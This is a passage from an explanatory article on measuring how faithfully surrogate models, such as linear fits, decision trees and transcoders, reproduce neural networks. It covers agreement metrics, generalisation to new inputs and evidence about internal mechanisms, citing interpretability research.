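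Errors also don't compound in this task. The agent trades only one unit at a time and pays no transaction costs, so a bad trade loses money at that step but doesn't change later prices or choices. With transaction costs, the simple rule might trade too often to make a profit, and doing nothing would become a more important action.

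## How is agreement measured, and does it last on new inputs?

If a network outputs "yes" for 5% of its inputs and "no" for the rest, a surrogate that always outputs "no" agrees with it 95% of the time but explains nothing about how the network decides. Every measure of fidelity has a similar weakness, so a single score means little unless the reader knows what it doesn't measure.

### Matching labels

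The simplest measure is the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the network give the same label. The table shows three surrogates of a network that outputs "yes" for 500 of 10,000 inputs.

| Surrogate outputs "yes" for | Agreement | Share of the network's "yes" inputs found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| no inputs | 95% | 0% | 0 |
| 250 of the network's 500, plus 250 others | 95% | 50% | 0.47 |
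| all of the network's 500, plus 500 others | 95% | 100% | 0.64 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach just by using each label as often as these two do:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the last row, the network outputs "yes" for 5% of inputs and the surrogate for 10%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, and kappa is 0.09/0.14 = 0.64.

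Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, and kappa doesn't correct for this. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither is a copy of the other.

One control is to distil a second, separately trained network and measure how well the copy matches the first network. In a test on CNNs that classified small photographs into 100 classes, copies of the second network often matched the first nearly as well as the first network's own copies did. The same control would work for a readable surrogate, such as a linear model, and would show how much of its agreement with a network is specific to that network.

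### Scores and probabilities

R² has a built-in baseline, since a surrogate that always outputs the network's average score gets 0. But R² also depends on how widely the network's scores vary. A typical error of 1 gives an R² of 0.99 if the scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.75 if it is 2. Adding very easy images to the test set can therefore raise R² without making the surrogate any better on the difficult ones. R² also depends on which quantity is being predicted. The stock-chart rule explained 73% of the variation in portfolio returns but only 31% of the variation in the network's predictions.

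R² can also be low even when every label matches. Suppose a surrogate always outputs a tenth of the network's logit, and a positive logit means "yes". The two models then agree on every label, but if the network's logits average zero, R² is only 0.19. The squared correlation, which some papers report instead, is 1 because scaling the outputs doesn't change it.

For probabilities, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

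KL = Σ pⱼ (log pⱼ − log qⱼ),

where pⱼ is the network's probability for class j and qⱼ is the surrogate's. It is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the labels match but the divergence is 0.23. If the network gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the surrogate reverses them, the labels differ but the divergence is only 0.0008. An average divergence can hide where the disagreement lies, because a few confident mistakes may contribute most of it.

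### Feature importances

A surrogate can match a network's outputs while relying on different input features, so some researchers also compare the two models' feature importances. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) describes this as measuring internal fidelity. One way is to compare the models' SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input features.

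Averaging the importances over many inputs can hide differences between the network and its surrogate. In the three-pixel example, the linear surrogate's weights are the pixels' average effects, so the averaged importances agree perfectly, even though the surrogate ignores the middle pixel and the network doesn't. Comparing the importances one image at a time would reveal the difference.

### What to report

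A fidelity figure should come with a description of the test inputs and the score of a trivial surrogate on them. It should also be broken down by class, because a rare class has little influence on the overall figure. For local surrogates, Yao and colleagues recommend stating how the neighbourhood was defined, how well the surrogate fits within it, and how much the explanation changes with the random seed and with small changes to the input.

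Agreement should also be reported separately for the images the network gets wrong. Suppose a network is 95% accurate and its surrogate agrees with it on 96% of images. The surrogate could match every correct answer and only a fifth of the mistakes, since 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96. Someone using the surrogate to investigate the network's errors would then be misled about most of them.

### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

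Coverage is the share of inputs for which a surrogate is claimed to hold. Local surrogates gain fidelity by covering fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that, of two surrogates with equal fidelity and complexity, the one with greater coverage is better because it is more general. A surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny region around one input probably isn't much use.

Yuan and colleagues define coverage and fidelity for if-then rules. Coverage is the share of the data that meets a rule's conditions, and fidelity is the share of those cases in which the network gives the rule's output. Adding a condition usually raises fidelity but lowers coverage, so describing the whole network takes more rules. Their algorithm collects rules that meet minimum levels of fidelity and coverage, then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered. They tested it on ten tabular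 data sets, using classifiers that were not CNNs. The rules covered nearly all the cases in most of the data sets.

High coverage and high fidelity can still be trivial if one answer is very common. For the network that outputs "yes" 5% of the time, the values of any feature unrelated to its output can be divided into low, medium and high. The rules "if low, no", "if medium, no" and "if high, no" each have a fidelity of about 95%, and together they cover every input. They would pass the 90% fidelity threshold, the strictest that Yuan and colleagues tested. Reporting coverage separately for the network's "yes" inputs would expose the problem, because no rule that predicts "yes" covers any of them.

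When a surrogate is made of if-then rules, a user can read the conditions to see which inputs it covers. Yao and colleagues define coverage for local surrogates differently, as the fraction of test cases with an acceptable fit. As with small sets of local models, checking whether the fit is acceptable for a new image requires the network's output.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

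In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on unfamiliar inputs. They used small transformers, which process sequences, rather than CNNs. The main task was to predict closing brackets in sequences such as ([])[], where each bracket must close with one of the same type. The 200,000 training sequences contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers scored predictions only for closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

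The transformer had two attention layers. In such a layer, each position has a query, a list of numbers that the layer compares with a key from each earlier position. The better the match, the more weight that earlier position receives. The second layer mostly used this process to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged:

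- They kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
- They grouped the queries and keys from those sequences into clusters, then replaced each query or key with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They gave all the weight to the best-matching key, which requires no data.

One study measured how often the simplified and original networks made the same prediction. It also compared the two networks' attention weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and compares each distribution with the average of the two.

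| Test sequences | Original's accuracy | Fewer directions, or clusters | All weight on one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | perfect | close match | close match |
| New bracket patterns | nearly perfect | worse than the original | close match |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | worse than the original | slightly better than the original |

With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns the two differed considerably, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Putting all the weight on one key had the opposite effect, making the original seem better than it was on deeply nested sequences. There, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight but still made a wrong prediction, apparently because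 it gave too much weight to other positions, which the simplified version ignored.

Judging by their errors, the simplified versions probably failed because they lost some of the finer information about bracket depth. They did preserve whether the depth was odd or even, which was one of the strongest patterns in the queries and keys. With eight directions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the training sequences may not have revealed all the directions the network needs for deeper nesting. Simplification may also remove features that vary little, even though the network relies on them for unfamiliar inputs.

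A larger transformer trained on Java code gave similar but less uniform results. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head (a separately trained part of an attention layer) at a time and measured agreement on characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but it was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting. The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and repeated words than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was lower overall on characters that the original model predicted incorrectly.

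In another task, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplification caused no noticeable gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but a small one when the sequences were longer than those in training. Passing a test on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore doesn't guarantee passing a test on another.

### What carries over to surrogates of CNNs

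These simplified transformers kept most of the original network, whereas a linear surrogate of a CNN replaces all of it, so the size of their gaps can't be assumed to apply to the surrogate. One likely cause of the gaps does apply, because least squares also gives little importance to anything that rarely varies in the fitting data. If a corner of the image is dark in every photograph used for the fit, the photographs contain no information about how the network responds when that corner is bright.

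A linear fit to the single ReLU from earlier can fail badly when the inputs shift. For inputs with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the best line has an R² of 0.99 and a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.07. If the mean moves to −2 and the line stays the same, the typical error rises to 2.1 and R² falls to about −800, because most of the inputs are now on the ReLU's flat side. Eshbaugh's housing surrogate showed a milder drop, from 0.65 for middle incomes to 0.29 for the lowest.

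Correlated features can cause the same problem, as with the corner pixel that happened to correlate with the toy network's output. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) describe a model that uses only x₂ and a surrogate that uses x₁ instead. If the two features become independent, and each is positive half the time, agreement falls from 100% to 50%.

They propose fitting the surrogate g to the worst case among small changes to each input:

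minimise the average over x of max over δ of loss(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)).

Here f is the original model, and δ is a change to the input, limited both for each feature and in total. If the average worst-case absolute error is at most ε, then the effects of changing one feature within these limits differ between the two models by at most 2ε on average. A surrogate that used x₁ in place of x₂ couldn't meet this condition for a small ε.

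Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their explanations on data from healthcare, criminal justice and education. The explanations agreed with the model better than those of LIME and SHAP when the population changed, and at least as well on the original population. None of the data were images. For a CNN, a surrogate that is robust to small changes in pixels may still fail when the photographs change from daytime to night-time, which alters almost every pixel.

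Even without such a shift, agreement on the fitting images can be a poor guide to agreement on new ones. Stanton and colleagues distilled CNNs into other CNNs, not into readable surrogates. The copies matched their teachers almost perfectly on the lightly altered photographs used for fitting. But when the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement on new photographs from the same collection was only 84.5%, and the best of many ways of altering the photographs raised it to 86%. Adding noise or unrelated images to the fitting data reduced agreement on real photographs. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement on test data also always fell short of 100%.

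Copies with the same architecture as their teacher also failed to match it, so a lack of capacity can't explain the disagreement. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to training. A copy that started close enough to the teacher's weights reached nearly 100% agreement on the fitting data, but one that started from random weights did not. When a surrogate trained by gradient descent, such as a soft decision tree, has low fidelity, the cause may therefore be poor training rather than a network too complicated for the surrogate to imitate. A linear surrogate fitted with the least-squares formula avoids this ambiguity, because the formula gives the weights with the lowest squared error on the fitting data.

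The most direct test for a CNN surrogate is to fit it to one collection of images, freeze its weights, and compare it with the network on another collection, such as night-time photographs. If the match is poor, fitting a second surrogate to the new images helps explain why. If the second surrogate matches well, a linear model can describe the network on both collections, but with different weights. If it also matches badly, the network's behaviour on the new images isn't close to linear.

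### Refitting can change the explanation

Two surrogates fitted to the same network with different queries can have the same fidelity but different structures. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) fitted 100 decision trees to a single random forest trained on simulated data, each time generating new inputs and labelling them with the forest's predictions. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases on average, and allowing more queries barely changed this. But the trees often differed in structure when each test was based on at most 10,000 or 100,000 queries. All 100 fits produced the same tree only when the limit was a million.

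So many queries are needed because two candidate tests can be almost equally good. Zhou and colleagues estimate how likely a fresh set of queries is to reverse the choice. If the better test's lead after 10,000 queries is half the standard deviation of the lead in a repeat, the chance of a reversal is about 31%. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing the chance to 10% takes 10,000 × (1.28/0.5)², or about 66,000 queries. If the tests are equally good, more queries cannot settle the choice.

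In a study of an 88-question survey for severe depression, the procedure used up to 500,000 queries per test, although only 836 people had answered the survey. The same tree appeared in 86 of 100 fits. Reaching a prediction took at most five questions, and the tree agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues point out that chance variation matters less if the tree replaces the forest, since the system then uses the tree to make decisions, and much more if people read the tree as an explanation of the forest.

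Trees with a linear model at each leaf can be just as unstable. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues fitted them to XGBoost models in 100 simulation runs (*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, 2023). With one algorithm and setting, the average R² on test data was 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.006, but the number of leaves ranged from 2 to 14. The data contained a smooth interaction, which a tree needs many splits to approximate. In another simulation, where four linear models described the true relationship exactly, the same algorithm produced four leaves in every run at one setting.

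Herbinger and colleagues also measured stability with the Rand index, the share of pairs of data points that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. This measure needs a baseline too. If two unrelated trees each divide the data into two equal leaves, the index is about 0.5. With 16 equal leaves it is about 0.88, because both trees put most pairs in different leaves. The researchers therefore compared only trees with the same number of leaves.

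Linear weights vary as well, especially when pixels are correlated. If two pixels each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of each weight is roughly

(standard deviation of the residual) / √(n(1 − ρ²)),

where n is the number of queries. With 1,000 queries and a residual standard deviation of 0.5, this is 0.016 for uncorrelated pixels and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.99. Using 100 times as many queries reduces both figures by a factor of ten. Researchers can generate unlimited noise images, but the supply of real photographs is limited, and adding altered copies changes the input distribution.

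When more queries aren't available, repeating the fit at least shows which parts of the explanation are reliable. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 local surrogates at each neighbourhood size, each on 200 points, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of every weight. If a weight's range includes zero, it doesn't show whether the feature counts for or against a class. For trees, the equivalent is to report how often each test appears across the refits, starting with those near the top.

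A stable surrogate can still be misleading. For example, refitting the linear model to all eight images of the three-pixel network gives the middle pixel a weight of zero every time. Refitting to new queries also leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't show whether retraining the network would change the surrogate. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a forest trained on a new sample would lead to a different tree. Explaining one particular CNN doesn't require that test, but a claim about what CNNs generally learn from a data set requires fitting surrogates to several separately trained networks.

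## Does a close match show how the network reaches its answer?

A close match doesn't show this, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which can return the same result for every list through quite different steps. Similarly, in the three-pixel example, the CNN, the decision tree with three tests, and the formula x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₃) give the same output for each of the eight possible images, so a fidelity score can't show which of them produced the outputs.

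Testing on unfamiliar inputs can distinguish computations that agree only on the images used for fitting, but not these three, which agree on every input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a test of behaviour can only separate mechanisms that behave differently.

### A match that points to the wrong feature

As the corner pixel example showed, a surrogate may not identify the right input features. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a photograph contains the hull of a boat and 0 if it doesn't, whatever else is in the picture. Half of the photographs contain a hull. Those with a hull also contain water, and those without a hull don't, with exceptions in 2% of the collection. A linear surrogate has two inputs, a water detector that is always right and a hull detector that is wrong 5% of the time. If the exceptions and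 the hull detector's errors are random, least squares gives water a weight of 0.72 and the hull a weight of 0.28, with an R² of 0.94.

The surrogate gives water more weight because water predicts a hull better than the imperfect hull detector does. Testing it on new photographs from the same collection would reveal nothing wrong. A surrogate with high fidelity can leave out a feature the network uses, so an audit should not rely on the surrogate alone.

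Editing the photographs exposes the mistake. Painting over only the water lowers the surrogate's output by 0.72 and leaves the network's unchanged. Painting over only the hull lowers the surrogate's output by just 0.28, but the network's drops from 1 to 0. Belrose and Rigg ran this kind of test when they removed ten directions from images of digits.

Such edits need a control, like painting over an irrelevant area of the same size, because the network may respond to the painted patch itself. An unchanged output also doesn't prove that the network ignores what was removed. If a network responds to either a hull or a sail, removing only the hull from a photograph with both makes no difference, and the dependence shows only when both are removed.

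The CNN, the tree and the formula above would give the same output for every edited photograph, because an edited photograph is just another input. Evidence about the mechanism therefore has to come from inside the network.

### Changing activations inside the network

Researchers can look for a proposed mechanism's intermediate steps in the network's activations. The tree for the three-pixel network first checks whether the middle pixel is bright. If the CNN worked this way, some internal value would record whether that pixel is bright, and changing that value while the network processes the image 101 would switch the output from 1 to 0.

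The CNN has no such value, because its only internal values before the maximum are the two filter responses. The first is 1 for the images 100 and 101, and the second is 1 for 010 and 110. Both are 0 for 000 and for 111, so they don't determine whether the middle pixel is bright. The logical rule "(x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0) or (x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0)" describes the computation better, because each of its alternatives corresponds to one filter response. Setting either response to 1 during a run on 000 changes the output to 1, as the rule predicts.

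In larger networks, researchers copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. They score a proposed algorithm by how often the network's output then changes as the algorithm predicts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perfect score identifies a single algorithm. They trained a small network, not a CNN, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a".

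The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto its activations with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and on average each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

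As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the first kind of search and from 38 to 910,000 in the second. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number but usually left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues accept that any explanation that passes may satisfy someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Identifying the algorithm requires stricter criteria, such as accounting for all the network's internal states and justifying every part left out. Even without such criteria, activation tests are useful for ruling out explanations, such as the tree here.

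### A CNN with a secret labelling rule

In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged other researchers to work out the secret rule behind the labels used to train a small CNN on MNIST digits. They had the trained network and the images, but not the labels. They knew there were two classes, that the rule was simple, and that the network classified 95.58% of test images correctly. They also had an image of a handwritten 1 as a clue.

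The researchers who solved the challenge first examined a layer of 200 units just before the network's output. They used principal component analysis to plot this layer's activations in two dimensions, and the images formed a V. The network assigned images near the corner of the V to class 0 and images along either arm to class 1. They then generated pictures that strongly activated each unit. Units associated with one arm responded to a shape like a 1, and those associated with the other arm responded to the same shape with light and dark reversed.

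From this they inferred a rule that subtracts mid-grey from the clue image and uses the result as pixel weights to calculate a weighted sum for each digit. The digit belongs to class 0 if the sum lies between two thresholds and to class 1 otherwise. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and Casper confirmed that the rule was correct.

An ordinary linear surrogate might well have failed to capture this rule. The score for class 1 is high at both ends of the weighted sum and low in the middle, so the falling and rising slopes could cancel, as they did for x·sin(x).

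The researchers also proposed a mechanism in which 48 of the 200 units detect resemblance to a 1, 31 detect resemblance to its negative, and 121 do nothing useful. They first set the detectors' activations to zero, but this was misleading. The second group's normal resting level is below zero, so a zero affected the rest of the network as a detection would. They then set the units to their lowest values in the data set. On images closer to the negative, switching off the second group reduced performance to chance, while switching off the first had almost no effect. On images closer to a 1, the results were reversed.

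A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaced the activations of all 200 units at once. Each unit received its activation on another image that the explanation treats as equivalent for that unit. For example, if the current image doesn't resemble a 1, a unit that detects 1s could receive its activation on any other image that doesn't resemble a 1. About 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. The rest changed, so the units probably carry some information that the explanation omits.

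The rule disagrees with the network for a different reason. The network mislabels about 4.4% of test images, so even the true labelling rule would agree with it only about 96% of the time. The rule explains what the network learned from its labels but not the network's mistakes. The tests also covered only the 200-unit layer, so they don't show how the convolutional layers detect the two shapes.

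### Should the model be readable from the start?

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which defends such explanations, quotes her argument that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with a model on 95% of patients, it gives a false account of the decision for at least some of the others, and a patient can't easily know which group they are in. A readable model that makes the decision itself doesn't have this problem.

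Rudin's proposal may reduce accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model with a readable one that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and the readable one 0.900. Whether that difference justifies using the opaque model depends on the decision. The gap could be larger for photographs, where a readable model would first need readable features.

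Readable models may also need explaining. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, warns that explanations read directly from them can contain any amount of redundant information. For example, if a decision tree tests x₁ first and then returns x₂ on both branches, every path includes x₁, although x₁ never affects the answer. This weakens the claim that readable models need no separate explanation, but the problem is much smaller than with a surrogate, because the redundant conditions are at least part of the model that makes the decision.

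Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be completely true to be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists often deliberately distort their theories. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise argues that readable models and surrogates are both simplifications, and can give understanding if people know where they depart from the truth.

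This condition is hard for a surrogate to meet. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes unreliable at high pressure, but a fidelity of 95% does not show where the other 5% lies. Finding out would require studying the residual. The comparison also overlooks that a readable model, though it simplifies the world, is an exact account of how it makes its own decisions, whereas a surrogate also simplifies the network it imitates.

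Rudin's proposal doesn't help when the network is the object of study. A biologist who wants to know why a particular CNN predicts that a stretch of DNA is active can't find out by training a readable model on the same DNA. Páez notes that simple models in science usually represent something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model. The surrogate therefore has to be accurate about the network, not just about DNA.

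### Stand-ins inside language models

Researchers studying language models face the same problem on a smaller scale when they replace parts of a network with readable substitutes. Most language models are transformers, which contain layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few of the transcoder's many features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on three language models and used them to trace computations through the MLPs. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* then replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

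Some researchers treat similar outputs as sufficient evidence for this kind of analysis. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image-generating model with transcoders and compared the images it produced for 512 prompts with the original model's. The images were qualitatively the same, so the paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". This conclusion assumes that equal outputs imply equal mechanisms, and the three-pixel network shows why that assumption can fail.

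Even the outputs may not match closely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with stand-ins for all its MLPs gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of prompts. Researchers can make the two models match exactly on a single prompt by adding back the stand-ins' errors, but those errors have no readable explanation.

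Olah shows that a transcoder trained to imitate a layer can match its output using a different method from the layer's. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder normally learns these two features for each number. But when one particular input, with a 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, even though the original layer had memorised nothing. Training rewards using few features, and the correct method needs three active features for that input, while a memorised answer needs only one.

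Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, tests them on a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features acted as a lookup table for the final answer. Training again favoured the shortcut, because letting an active feature contribute to another layer raises the training loss much less than activating a new one.

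### Do the features belong to the original?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly debated whether the features they find in these stand-ins exist in the original model. Part of the debate concerns sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting its output from its input. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each type explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

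Korznikov and colleagues then used activations from real language models. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they held some components at or near random values.

| Measure | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

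The last row is the most worrying, because it involves changing the model's activations and not just matching them. But some of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new directions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. In many settings, autoencoders trained on the randomised models had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to those trained on trained models.

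*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for the features of 13 transcoders in the original layers. Some features closely copied a single neuron, with nearly the same input and output weights. In later layers, these "neuron features" typically accounted for around half of all feature activity.

The other features had much weaker links to the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes with each input. In one model, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was the same with the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 with the rest alone. When they trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were, in most settings, neuron features. In a transcoder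 with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared. This is close to the original layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts positive and negative activations separately.

This doesn't prove that the other features are artifacts. Some features that reappeared were not neuron features, and a Jacobian describes only small changes to the input. The transcoders also had features for many specific word pairs that no single neuron detected, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these pairs.

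Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, reports that several groups have re-implemented circuit tracing and reproduced many of the original findings. But these groups also used transcoders, so their results may share the same distortions.

Experiments on the original model are better evidence. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "Texas" feature became active in the stand-in before the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard such experiments as the best available standard, because a wrong explanation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They add that the changed features still come from the stand-in.

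### Proposed remedies

Olah proposes training a transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian as well as its output. A transcoder and the layer can have different slopes even where their outputs agree. In the absolute-value example, suppose the special feature sets each of the first three outputs to ReLU(3(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 8). When all three inputs are 1, each output is 1, which is correct. But if x₁ falls to 0.9, all three outputs fall to 0.7, while the original layer gives 0.9, 1 and 1.

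Comparing full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah's method multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results. In the toy example, this removed the special feature. Olah warns that a transcoder might imitate the slopes without learning the mechanism, and that a perfect match may be undesirable if neurons represent several features at once. Two functions with the same slopes everywhere have the same outputs, apart from a constant, so comparing slopes amounts to checking behaviour on inputs near the data. This can reveal a lot about a single ReLU layer, but a more basic limit is that it can't distinguish two multi-layer networks that give the same output for every input.

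Researchers can also test stand-ins where the right answer is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which each MLP output is, by design, the sum of a few known vectors. Transcoders recovered these vectors better than sparse autoencoders did, with 52.6% higher average similarity. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests whether stand-in layers work when combined with original ones. When trained without an extra term designed for this, the stand-ins still reproduced the internal activations closely, but the combined models' output probabilities were further from the original model's.

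Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each of the network's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original, rather than fitting a separate model. For any input, only a few pieces should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most. This is a much harder test than removing all the unnecessary pieces at once, where errors in different pieces could cancel out.

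Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected. Because the pieces are parts of the network's weights, this kind of explanation is closer to the mechanism than a surrogate's. But a matrix can be split in many ways, and the result depends on how the method measures simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues say that such methods can work with any architecture, which would include CNNs, but they demonstrated theirs on a transformer.
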